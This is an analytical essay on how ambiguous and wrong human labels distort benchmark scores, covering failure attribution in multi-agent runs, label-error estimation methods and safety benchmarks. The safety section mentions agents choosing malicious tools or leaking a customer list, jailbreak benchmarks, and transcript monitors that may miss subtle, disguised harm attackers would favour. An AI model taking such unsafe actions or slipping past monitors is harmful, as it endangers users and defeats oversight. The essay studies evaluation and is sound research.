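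Of the steps that at least one annotator marked as incorrect, all three annotators marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Based on these shares, when one annotator marked a step, a given other annotator also marked it about 48% of the time.

The annotators were listing mistakes, including repeated ones, rather than choosing the decisive step, so the 56.1% does not mean that they disagreed about the cause of more than half the failures. If one annotator listed every small slip and another only the serious ones, many steps would have a single mark even if both blamed the same step for the failure. TraceElephant's three annotators answered a narrower question and reached a first-round alpha of 0.64 on the decisive step.

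To score judges, In and colleagues rank the steps of each run by how many annotators marked them, and leave out steps that nobody marked. A judge reads the run three times and lists all the errors it finds each time, and its three lists are merged into a ranking in the same way. They then compare the two rankings with nDCG, a measure from web search:

DCG = Σ_k g_k / log₂(k + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the judge's ranking / DCG of the annotators' ranking

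Here g_k is the value of the step the judge put in position k. With linear gain, the value is proportional to the number of annotators who marked the step. With exponential gain, steps that all three marked count for much more. The main results use exponential gain and only the first five positions.

Suppose all three annotators of the hotel run mark the searcher, two also mark the planner, and one also marks the checker. With linear gain, the annotators' ranking has a DCG of 3 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. A judge that ranks the planner first, the searcher second and the checker third has a DCG of 2 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.39, and an nDCG of 0.92. A judge that names only the searcher has an nDCG of 0.63. A judge that lists the searcher, planner and checker in that order but wrongly adds the writer at the end still scores 1.00, because nDCG does not penalize false alarms at the end of a list.

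| | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.128 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.294 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.375 | 0.784 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.425 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.431 | 0.676 |
| o3-mini | 0.437 | 0.394 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.440 | 0.789 |
| Best mixture of three models | 0.496 | 0.823 |

Nearly all the scores are far above random. The exception is o3-mini, which scores slightly below random on the CaptainAgent runs with linear gain (0.409 against 0.415).

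In and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the judges' explanations against the annotators' from 1 to 10. Most models averaged between 7.4 and 8.3. GPT-5.1's own explanations were among those it rated, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the models in much the same order.

### Were the older benchmarks to blame?

From these results, In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on Who&When came largely from the benchmark's design. The comparison cannot establish this, because they changed almost everything at once. MP-Bench has new runs, new labels, newer models and a different metric. Its judges also get three attempts, and they list every error instead of having to pick one.

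The prompt also changed, and now numbers the steps of the log. Ma and colleagues had already more than tripled GPT-4o's step accuracy on Who&When's Magentic-One runs by adding only step numbers, so the numbering could explain part of the improvement that In and colleagues credit to accepting several perspectives.

A better test would score the same answers twice, once against all three annotators' marks and once against a single label per run. If the single label were the problem, the judges' wrong answers under that label should often be steps that another annotator marked. Comparing each annotator with the other two would also give a human score. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs is close to the best possible score or far below it.

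If judges did well mainly because they could express several perspectives, making them repeat nearly the same answer each time should lower their scores. To test this, In and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, from 1 to 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell only from 0.592 to 0.587 across both kinds of run, and GPT-5.1's stayed at 0.552. Only Qwen3-8B's dropped sharply, from 0.455 to 0.389. Variety between attempts evidently mattered little for most models, though each answer could already list several steps.

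Repeated attempts by the same model disagree about as much as the annotators do, which In and colleagues take as a sign that the models reflect different human perspectives. But the models and the annotators could disagree equally often about entirely different steps. Exponential gain makes this harder to check because most of a judge's score comes from steps that all the annotators marked, where their perspectives don't differ.

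MP-Bench also has a plateau. Four models from two companies scored between 0.425 and 0.440 on the Magentic-One runs, and the newer GPT-5.1 scored lower. These scores are below any limit set by human disagreement, because combining one attempt from each of three models gave 0.479 to 0.496 with the same total number of attempts. The models must have ranked different steps well, and a single better model could presumably match the combined score.

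In and colleagues attribute this gain to the models' complementary ways of reasoning. But more attempts by a single model helped almost as much, and o3-mini reached 0.486 with ten attempts. Some of that gain may come from the metric, because more attempts produce longer lists of steps, and extra steps at the end of a list can raise the score but never lower it.

### Careless answers, small panels and missed facts

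If every answer is kept, careless ones can be mistaken for real differences in perspective. Cabitza and colleagues accept that some divergent labels come from error, inattention or negligence, and list separating these from the rest as a problem for future research. Aroyo and Welty set aside the unclear sentences, then look for workers who often disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with anyone else. They report that this method is more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers.

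That works with a crowd but poorly with a panel of three, where someone who notices subtle mistakes that the other two miss would look the same as someone who marks steps carelessly. MP-Bench does have the written reasons that a VariErr-style second round would need, but until the annotators review them, nobody knows how many of the marks made by only one annotator would be judged valid.

Three people also give only a very coarse measure of opinion. If 30% of qualified readers would mark a step as incorrect, there is a 34% chance that none of the three does, and the benchmark then treats the step as correct. If 80% would mark it, all three do so only 51% of the time. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes the same problem with small panels in general. Aroyo and Welty found that the mix of answers stabilized at 15 to 20 workers per sentence, and Cabitza and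 colleagues suggest at least 12 for a yes/no question. Using fifteen annotators for MP-Bench would have taken about 1,700 hours.

VariErr is limited evidence that a few experts predict label errors better than a crowd, because its comparison is biased towards the experts. Counting how many of its four annotators chose a label predicted errors with an average precision of 40.8, against 32.5 for the same count among ChaosNLI's 100 annotators. But the same four people later decided what counted as an error, and a label that only one of them had given needed only one person to withdraw it.

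A deeper objection is that a technical question may have an answer the experts missed. Aroyo and Welty claim that outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, contrasts the emotion in a text, which is a matter of judgement, with the weight of an ox, which a scale can measure whatever the crowd guesses. Failure attribution involves both kinds of question. When a task in MP-Bench came without a correct answer, the annotators had to work one out. If two of them reached different answers and so blamed different steps, at least one was probably wrong.

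In the hotel run, checking the web page settles whether $140 was the price for one night, but whether a vague instruction counts as a mistake depends on the benchmark's definition of a mistake.

Perspectivists can reply that missed facts are a reason to keep minority answers. Cabitza and colleagues point out that some cases are so complex that most raters get them wrong and the experts are in the minority. If a vote discards the answer of the one annotator who noticed the vague instruction, nobody will think to run the replay that could prove that annotator right.

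## How can label error be estimated without a perfect answer key?

Replays and second readings can show that a label is wrong, but they take a lot of work, and most benchmarks have neither. Statistical methods instead use answers that people and models have already given to estimate how many labels are wrong. Each method assumes something about how mistakes arise, and its estimate can be far off if that assumption is false.

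### Working out accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records in which the true response is unknown and observers make mistakes. Their model assumes that each case has one true answer and that, given that answer, observers make mistakes independently. Each observer has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each answer for each true answer. In failure attribution, an annotator might blame the planner in 90% of the runs where the planner was at fault and in 20% of the runs where the searcher was at fault.

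The matrices and the true answers are both unknown, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Guess the true label of every run, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these labels to estimate the confusion matrices, and count how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how probable each label is for each run, which gives reliable annotators more weight.
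4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities barely change.

In step 3, the probability that label c is the true one is proportional to

(how common c is) × (the product, over all annotators, of the probability of the answer they gave if c is true)

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three annotators say whether the planner was at fault, yes and no are equally common, and each annotator is as accurate on one as on the other. Annotators a and b, with accuracies p_a and p_b, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

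A_ab = p_a p_b + (1 − p_a)(1 − p_b)

If d = 2p − 1, so that d is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right, this simplifies to

2A_ab − 1 = d_a d_b

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of runs, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only annotator 1:

d_1² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64

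So d_1 is 0.8, d_2 is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and d_3 is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. The accuracies are 90%, 80% and 75%.

The loop gradually approaches the same figures. The annotators match the majority vote on 89.5%, 84.5% and 80.5% of runs, which overstates the accuracy of the two weaker ones because their own votes help decide the majority. One more pass lowers the estimates to 88.4%, 81.8% and 76.8%.

These accuracies also help settle disputes. If annotator 3 alone says no, the odds are 12 to 1 that the answer is yes (9 × 4 / 3). If annotator 1 alone says no, the odds of yes are only 12 to 9 (a 57% probability), yet a majority vote would treat the two runs alike.

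Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce the same agreement, so the method also has to assume that annotators do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to language-model judges, uses the majority vote to decide which label is which.

### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

If annotators make the same mistakes, their agreement inflates the model's estimate of their accuracy. Suppose 20% of runs contain a trap that fools all three annotators, and on the rest each is independently right 90% of the time. Their true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Each pair agrees on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 85.6% of runs, so the formula gives d² = 0.712 and an accuracy of 92%, which is 20 points too high. This error can't be detected from their answers, because the model fits them perfectly: three annotators who are independently right 92% of the time would produce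 the same pattern of votes.

This matters most when the annotators are language models, which often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), seven judges, the best from each of seven model families, provided as much information as 1.93 independent judges. On MNLI, a dataset of inference questions similar to SNLI, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, less often than a majority vote. It did better on another inference dataset, but the best single judge there still beat every way of combining them. Choosing models from different families may not help much, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors had models from two different families.

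*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) tries to model the dependence between judges that share prompts or weaknesses. This could keep two nearly identical judges from counting as two independent votes. If every judge makes the same mistake, though, detecting it still requires outside evidence.

Ambiguity is another problem for the model. If annotators of the hotel run split between the searcher, the planner and the checker, the model has to count at least two of these answers as mistakes. It also needs distinct categories, and *AGORA* (2026) points out that it is misspecified when the underlying quality is continuous, as the vagueness of a planner's instruction probably is.

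### Using a model to find suspicious labels

In many benchmarks, most runs have only one label, so there is no agreement between annotators to analyse. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a model's predicted probabilities in place of additional annotators. The model must not have been trained on the case it is predicting, because it could then repeat the label.

The method gives each label its own threshold, which is the average probability the model assigns to that label on cases where the annotators chose it. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 for the planner and 0.70 for the searcher. If a run is labeled planner but the model gives the searcher 0.75, the method counts it as a planner label that should probably be a searcher label. If the model gives the searcher only 0.65, the method doesn't count the run, even though the searcher is the model's first choice. Separate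 thresholds allow for models that are more confident about some labels than others. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones to check first.

Confident learning assumes that every case has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that label. In failure attribution, the chance surely also depends on the run, because a vague instruction is harder to judge than a wrong total. The method can also report correct labels as errors when categories overlap. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it estimated that 645 images of missiles were wrongly labeled "projectile", although a missile is a projectile.

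Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used datasets and had flagged cases reviewed by five people each. On average, the reviewers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the confirmed errors made up at least 3.3% of the labels. The true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the unflagged labels.

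Many of the confirmed errors would count as ambiguous under a stricter definition of error. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, reviewers agreed on the model's suggested replacement for 1,428 (49%). They thought both labels applied to 597 images and neither to 293, and they reached no majority on the other 598. On IMDB film reviews, they reached no majority on 552 of the 725 confirmed errors. The 3.3% is therefore better understood as the share of labels that most reviewers would not endorse than as the share with a known correction.

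Correcting or removing these labels did not change the ranking of models. But on the images with a clear correction, larger networks tended to match the original wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. A powerful model may have learned the annotators' mistakes, in which case confident learning would miss them.

### Estimating the lowest possible error

When several people label each case, researchers can estimate the ceiling directly from the votes. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* did this for Fashion-MNIST by averaging the share of annotators who would give the less popular of two answers:

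lowest error = mean of min(c, 1 − c)

Here c is the share who would give one of the two answers. With more than two answers, the lowest error is 1 − C, where C is the ceiling defined earlier.

The estimate of minimum error depends on who labelled the examples and what they could see. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one neural network's error was below the minimum estimated from people's labels. The original images and labels came from internet searches for particular objects, but the roughly 50 people who later labelled each image saw only a shrunken version. When the researchers scored the network against answers drawn from those people, its error rose to about the minimum or slightly above. Likewise, in failure attribution, a ceiling estimated from people who read only the agents' messages would not apply to labels from people who also saw the agents' instructions.

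Using a judge's stated confidence would be easier than collecting a panel's votes, but it can give a badly wrong estimate even when the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives an example with two equally common classes that a perfect predictor could always tell apart. A model that always gives each class a probability of 50% is calibrated, but its confidence implies a lowest achievable error of 50% when the true figure is zero. The paper also proves that one method of recalibrating the probabilities gives the right answer with enough data, provided that the original probabilities rank the cases in the right order.

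### Small panels make the ceiling look too high

Nobody knows the true share c, so researchers use the share of votes in a panel. Small panels often look more united than the population they come from. Suppose opinion on a run is evenly split between the planner and the searcher, so the true ceiling is 0.50. Three annotators all agree a quarter of the time, giving a top vote share of 1. Otherwise they split two to one, giving a top share of 2/3. The average is

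¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75

Larger panels reduce this bias slowly:

| Annotators | Average top vote share | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Ushio and colleagues prove that estimating the lowest possible error from vote shares never gives too high a figure on average. The bias is worst when annotators split evenly between two answers, and it shrinks much faster as labels are added when most annotators favour one answer. For CIFAR-10, divided into two classes and with about 50 labels per image, they show that the bias is less than 0.3 percentage points. Their proof covers only questions with two answers.

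Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias. In the evenly split example with three annotators, all three pairs agree a quarter of the time and only one pair agrees otherwise, so the average agreement is the correct 50%. The range from A to √A is therefore safer than a top vote share when only two or three people have labelled each run, though it may be wide.

### How far one ceiling moved

Corrections for small annotator panels exist, but their estimates can differ greatly. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compared several on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.41 annotators per text. The estimates below are for seven broad emotion categories. NSB is designed for small samples, but it overestimated the lowest achievable error in Inoshita's simulations.

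| Method | Lowest possible error | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares, after removing estimated noise | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Vote shares | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| NSB | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The classifier Inoshita tested was right 61.2% of the time. This was 13 points below the ceiling estimated from vote shares, but above the ceiling estimated with NSB.

Inoshita also divided the lowest possible error by the classifier's actual error to find what share of that error no classifier could avoid. When Inoshita used separate groups of annotators to estimate the ceiling and to score the classifier, the ratio ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the method. With a true ceiling, the ratio could exceed 1 only by chance, so Inoshita treats a value above 1 as a warning that something is wrong with the estimate. After varying the settings further, Inoshita concluded only that at least about 33% of the error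 was unavoidable.

This lower limit applies to only one classifier. For GPT-4o-mini, which made more errors, the corresponding share was 28.5%. The noise model also covers only random slips, so it would count a consistent mistake by many annotators as real ambiguity.

In a simulation with three labels per case and a true lowest possible error of 26.1%, the estimate from vote shares was 7.2 points too low and the NSB estimate was 6.4 points too high. A method that learned typical patterns of disagreement from the whole dataset was off by only 0.1 points on average. The simulation favored this method because the data came from the same family of distributions that it assumes. Even so, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time.

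Removing the noise introduces its own error. When Inoshita simulated data with as many annotators per text as the real data had, the estimated noise rate averaged 37.5%, but the true rate was 21.2%. The method could not separate annotators' mistakes from the small-panel bias with so few annotators. It needed about 15 labels per case.

### Asking the same person twice

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use annotators' consistency with themselves to separate slips from stable opinions. They define a person's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question many times without remembering earlier answers. If the person departs from it with probability f each time, two answers to a yes/no question will differ with probability

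r = 2f(1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Their main example is a dataset of online comments that people rated as toxic or not. Among comments in one band of disagreement, people contradicted their own earlier answer 29.1% of the time, which gives f = 0.176. If 60% of the raw votes call a comment toxic, the estimated share of people whose primary label is toxic is

(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

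So the ceiling for that comment rises from 60% to 65%, and the other 35% of people seem to hold a stable opposing view.

Gordon and colleagues then estimated how well a perfect predictor of the majority answer would match individual people:

| Task | Against raw answers | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
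| Meaning of a word in context | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The large correction for credibility is the least certain, because that dataset had no repeated answers. For credibility and the last two tasks, they estimated f from how well a model could predict each person's answers from other people's. On adult content, where they could try both methods, this one gave 83.5%, while repeated answers gave 79.5%.

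Whether a model has reached its ceiling can also depend on the metric. One toxic-comment classifier had a ROC AUC (the chance that it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one) of 0.973 against majority labels. Against individuals' primary labels, its ROC AUC was 0.726, almost the same as the 0.734 for always giving the majority answer. But its precision, the share of flagged comments that people considered toxic, was only 0.514, far below the 0.774 for the majority answer.

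To test the method, Gordon and colleagues used comments that the same person had rated at least three times, and took that person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction closed only 27.4% of the gap between the raw estimate of accuracy and the one based on these labels. The method also can't detect a mistake that someone makes every time, such as always overlooking the checker's instructions.

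### What one label per run cannot show

Suppose a benchmark has one label for each of 100 failed runs, and a judge matches 80 of them. The labels might all be right and the judge wrong 20 times, or the judge might always be right and 20 labels wrong. Or every run might be ambiguous, with 80% of careful annotators choosing the judge's answer and 20% choosing another. In that last case no label is wrong, and no judge could have a higher expected score. All three cases can produce the same data, so the labels and the judge's answers can't distinguish them without a further assumption.

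Asking more people would help to identify the first situation, because nearly everyone would confirm the labels that the judge missed. But a stable minority could still be either right or mistaken. Different kinds of data narrow down different parts of the problem:

| Data | What they can show | What they leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One label per run and a model's predictions | Which labels to check first | Whether the label or the model is wrong |
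| Several independent annotators | How opinion divides | Whether the minority is mistaken |
| The same annotator, weeks later | How many answers are slips | Mistakes the annotator repeats |
| Written reasons | Whether people read the facts differently or apply different standards | Mistakes that sound reasonable to every reader |
| A random sample checked by experts | The approximate share of wrong labels | Cases on which experts disagree |

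The expert sample must include labels that judges matched and be fairly large. If experts find 10 errors in 100 randomly chosen labels, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. The experts should also be able to answer "more than one step is defensible". Otherwise they will have to pick a single step even when the case is ambiguous, and the label will be counted as either correct or wrong.

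### Labels with hundreds of possible steps

These methods work best when the same few answers apply to every case. A log in *LongRCA Bench* averages 156 steps, so a full confusion matrix would need more than 24,000 probabilities for each annotator, but the benchmark's main stage has only 310 pairs of annotations. More data would not solve the underlying problem, which is that step 12 of one run does not correspond to step 12 of another. Agent roles suit these methods better if the same roles appear in every run.

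Dawid and Skene's idea still works for steps if each annotator has a single accuracy instead of a matrix. With so many possible steps, two people who make independent mistakes will rarely choose the same wrong one, so their agreement is close to the product of their accuracies. LongRCA's 40.3% agreement would imply an average accuracy of about 63%, which is also the upper bound given by the inequality from Xu and colleagues. But mistakes in a real log probably cluster on conspicuous steps. If two annotators who were both wrong chose the same step half the time, the same agreement would imply an accuracy of 55%. Both figures assume that each run has one right step.

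Confident learning could treat each step as a separate yes/no question about whether it caused the failure. However, the answers within a run are linked. A wrong label marks a non-causal step as the cause and the causal step as non-causal, which the method would treat as two separate errors. With one causal step in 156, even a low false-alarm rate would also flag far more non-causal steps than real mistakes.

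Small-panel bias can be worse when many answers are possible. If ten steps were equally defensible, the ceiling would be 10%, but the top vote share among three annotators would average 43%. Reviewers could reduce the number of options by grouping steps that belong to the same action, such as the five consecutive log entries in LongRCA that recorded one pricing mistake. They would need to group steps before seeing the votes, or they might combine some just because annotators had disagreed about them.

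Repeated readings are easier to adapt. When there are many possible steps and slips seldom coincide, dividing annotators' agreement with each other by their agreement with their own earlier answers estimates how often their stable answers match. If LongRCA's annotators reread the runs after a month and named the same step in 70% of them, their stable answers would match in about 0.403 / 0.70 = 58% of pairs, and slips would account for roughly 17 of the 60 points of disagreement. Rereading 100 runs would take one annotator 50 to 67 hours at LongRCA's usual pace, and annotators who remembered their first answers would make the labels look more stable than they are.

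## What does label ambiguity change in safety benchmarks?

Like failure-attribution benchmarks, safety benchmarks rely on human labels, but developers and buyers may also use safety scores to decide whether a system is fit to release. Bad labels can then lead them to release a dangerous system or hold back a safe one. Annotators usually agree fairly well on whether something was unsafe, but less well on why.

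### Diagnosing unsafe agent runs

For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,000 agent trajectories with simulated tools, of which 497 are unsafe. A judge first decides whether a trajectory is unsafe. If it is, the judge also identifies the risk source (where the danger came from, such as a hidden instruction on a web page), the failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and the real-world harm, choosing from 8, 14 and 10 categories respectively. Each unsafe trajectory has one label of each kind.

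Three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe runs. The table shows how often their labels matched the benchmark's, alongside the best model's scores on all the unsafe runs.

| Label | Annotators' average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 84.7% | 46.8% |
| Failure mode | 67.3% | 16.5% |
| Real-world harm | 84.7% | 40.6% |

Some of the failure modes overlap. In one run, the agent chose a malicious tool. All four judges shown in the example recognised the run as unsafe but picked broader categories, such as taking an unconfirmed or over-privileged action. An agent that uses a dangerous tool without checking it has arguably both chosen a malicious tool and taken an unconfirmed action.

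Ambiguity explains only part of the low scores. The best model matched 16.5% of the failure-mode labels, while the annotators matched 67.3% on average. A judge that did as well as an average annotator would score about 51 points higher than the model. The human figure is rough, but even if the true average were 54%, near the bottom of the plausible range for 50 runs, the gap would be more than 37 points. The model was also far behind on risk source and harm, where people agreed well.

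Training on 2,000 more runs from the same generator also raised a small Qwen model's accuracy, from 3.0% to 12.3% on failure mode and from 6.6% to 32.2% on risk source. The model may have learned patterns specific to the generator as well as how to diagnose failures, but the labels were clearly not what had kept its failure-mode accuracy at 3%.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the prompt. The annotators' rule for choosing between plausible labels was to take the earliest factor that made the run unsafe as the risk source and the dominant unsafe behaviour as the failure mode. Li and colleagues' published prompt template requires exactly one category of each kind but doesn't mention this rule. Naagarajan and Streif more than doubled a judge's score on one set of runs by explaining a labelling convention, so a fuller prompt might help here too.

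Before the benchmark's release, five reviewers checked every label. They changed the safe/unsafe label on only five runs and the failure mode on 67, or 13% of the unsafe runs. The independent annotators disagreed with the final failure mode about 33% of the time. Reviewers apparently accept many existing labels that they would not have chosen themselves. The five safe/unsafe changes may therefore also understate how often people would disagree about whether a run is safe. The independent annotators saw only unsafe runs, so their labels can't be used to test this.

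### Who is judging

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) deliberately collected varied opinions. They asked 123 Americans of different ages and ethnicities to judge the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. After they removed 19 raters for low-quality work, each conversation had 104 ratings. The majority's verdict differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert called the reply unsafe and the majority called it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

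Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for differences between groups of raters in the same data. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature before changing the subject. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called that unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less called it safe. These comparisons don't show that age or education caused the difference, and many people will not share their group's majority view.

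The way DICES combines answers probably adds to the disagreement. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each reply, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. If a rater said "yes" by mistake 1% of the time on each question, and the mistakes were independent, they would mark about 15% of safe replies as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

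### Recent agreement figures

Recent safety datasets cover several kinds of question. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) had people judge replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), annotators chose whether a system should allow a request, refuse it, send it for review or warn the user. The other datasets in the table concern agents. *AURA-Eval* (2026) covers individual actions, *AgentBoundary* (2026) tool use, and *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) agents that operate phones. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) and *LPS-Bench* (2026), annotators judged whole trajectories.

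| Source | Question | Agreement | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Does the reply break the policy? | 0.88 | 40 |
| *Guarding with Judgment* | Allow, warn, review or refuse? | 85.5% | 27,819 |
| *AURA-Eval* | Was the action safe? | 88.9% | 84 |
| *AgentBoundary* | How risky were the tool calls? | 91.5% | 128 groups of runs |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | Was the output safe? | 85.0% | 40 borderline |
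| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Was the run safe? | 80.0% | 160 |
| *LPS-Bench* | Was the run safe? | 97.2% | 216 |

These figures are much higher than the 40% to 50% typical for exact steps, but chance accounts for more of the agreement. If safe and unsafe runs were equally common, 80% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.6.

High reliability for the verdict can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers score each of 40 replies from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it helped someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a reply that scores 2 on either scale breaks the policy. Reliability was 0.88 for the verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scores. Reviewers who disagree about whether a score should be 0 or 1 still reach the same verdict, as do two reviewers who each give a 2 on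 a different scale. After this check, a single person labelled each of the remaining 819 replies.

### Unclear policies, missing facts and different values

Suppose an agent emails a customer list to an outside address, and annotators disagree about whether this was safe. The policy may forbid sharing "sensitive data" without specifying whether names and email addresses count. The log may not show whether the address belongs to a contractor who was allowed to have the list. Or the annotators may have all the facts and read the policy the same way, but differ on how much privacy a customer is owed.

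An unclear policy is the easiest source of ambiguity to fix. In DICES, some raters called a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, but the expert labels treated such replies as safe. One more sentence in the instructions could settle which rule to apply. Maple and colleagues keep the scoring guide separate from the rule that turns scores into violations, so they can move the threshold without relabelling everything. Policies also differ between benchmarks. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven benchmarks and keeps each one's definition of unsafe, because no single definition fits them all.

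More annotators would not supply missing facts. *AURA-Eval* dropped four cases because the scenario contained no clear user request, so nobody could tell what the agent was supposed to do. Writing the request into the scenario would have solved this. For real agents, the log should include the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and what happened after the action. According to studies cited in *Protect* (2025), ignoring context makes about 5% of labels on ordinary online posts wrong. Annotators for *Guarding with Judgment* recorded separately whether they had the evidence they needed and could answer "uncertain", which helps show which cases lacked the necessary facts.

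Annotators often cannot tell what a user intends. Someone who asks how a piece of malware spreads may be defending a network or attacking one. Annotators can then only label the request by what a careful system should do without knowing the intent, which is again a question of policy.

Differences in values remain even when everyone has the same facts and instructions. The benchmark's owner can choose one standard and say whose it is, or keep the full range of answers, as perspectivists recommend. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a reply counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects groups that a majority vote would overrule, but it can only add flags, so it will also increase false alarms.

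To find out why annotators disagree, Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's labels. The model learned which combinations of features, such as "model: changing the subject", led that person to answer "unsafe". As a test, they had GPT-4o produce two sets of labels, treating weapons as safe in one and drugs as safe in the other, and the learned rules differed only on those two topics. When they applied the method to DICES, they found raters whose answers depended on what the user had said, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Those answers are mistakes, which clearer rater training should reduce.

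The method doesn't show whether a rater who objects to a change of subject has misread the policy or holds a different view of what is safe. I would clarify the policy and ask the same people again. If they still disagree and have all the relevant facts, the disagreement is more likely to reflect their values.

### Dropping the contested cases

Removing contested cases so that every remaining label is sound can raise the measured detection rate. Suppose a monitor, a model that reads agents' transcripts and flags unsafe ones, catches 45 of 50 clearly unsafe transcripts. It also flags 12 of another 30 that annotators could not agree on. Dropping the contested transcripts gives a detection rate of 45/50 = 90%. Counting them all as unsafe gives (45 + 12) / (50 + 30) = 71%.

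The true rate could lie outside that range. If the 12 contested transcripts that the monitor flagged are unsafe and the 18 that it passed are safe, it caught 57 of 62 unsafe transcripts, or 92%. If the reverse is true, it caught 45 of 68, or 66%, and the 12 flags were false alarms. These figures assume that each contested transcript has a right answer that someone could eventually find.

Relying on the 90% figure is risky because contested transcripts are not a random sample. People disagree about subtle or disguised harm, which monitors are also likely to miss and attackers have a strong incentive to use. Developers who are allowed to decide which cases are contested can also easily raise their own scores.

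In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, dropping contested runs automatically raised the judge's agreement with human labels. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 32 of 160 runs. The judge, GPT-5.4, matched 78.1% of all individual labels, but 85.2% of the labels on the 128 runs where the pair agreed. When two annotators give opposite answers to a yes/no question, any answer from the judge matches exactly one of them, so its score on the contested runs had to be 50%.

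The 128 agreed runs aren't necessarily clear either. If opinion were evenly split on 64 of the 160 runs, pairs of annotators would disagree on about 32 of them and agree by chance on the other 32. Even a perfect judge would miss about 16 of those 32, and GPT-5.4 missed 19 of the 128 agreed runs. Ambiguity could therefore explain nearly all of GPT-5.4's misses, unlike the best model's misses on ATBench.

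Excluding contested cases distorts results less when there are few of them. *LPS-Bench* excluded six runs and found that its automatic judge matched 96.2% of the rest. Counting all six as misses would lower this figure to 93.5%.

### Excusing a weakness or blocking a sound system

A developer who finds bad labels may start to blame them for real failures. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard, a small model that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. Its developers reviewed 1,420 of its errors on public benchmarks. They judged the label wrong in 77% of the cases where the guard apparently missed a harmful prompt, but in only 3% of its apparent false alarms. Correcting those labels cut the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

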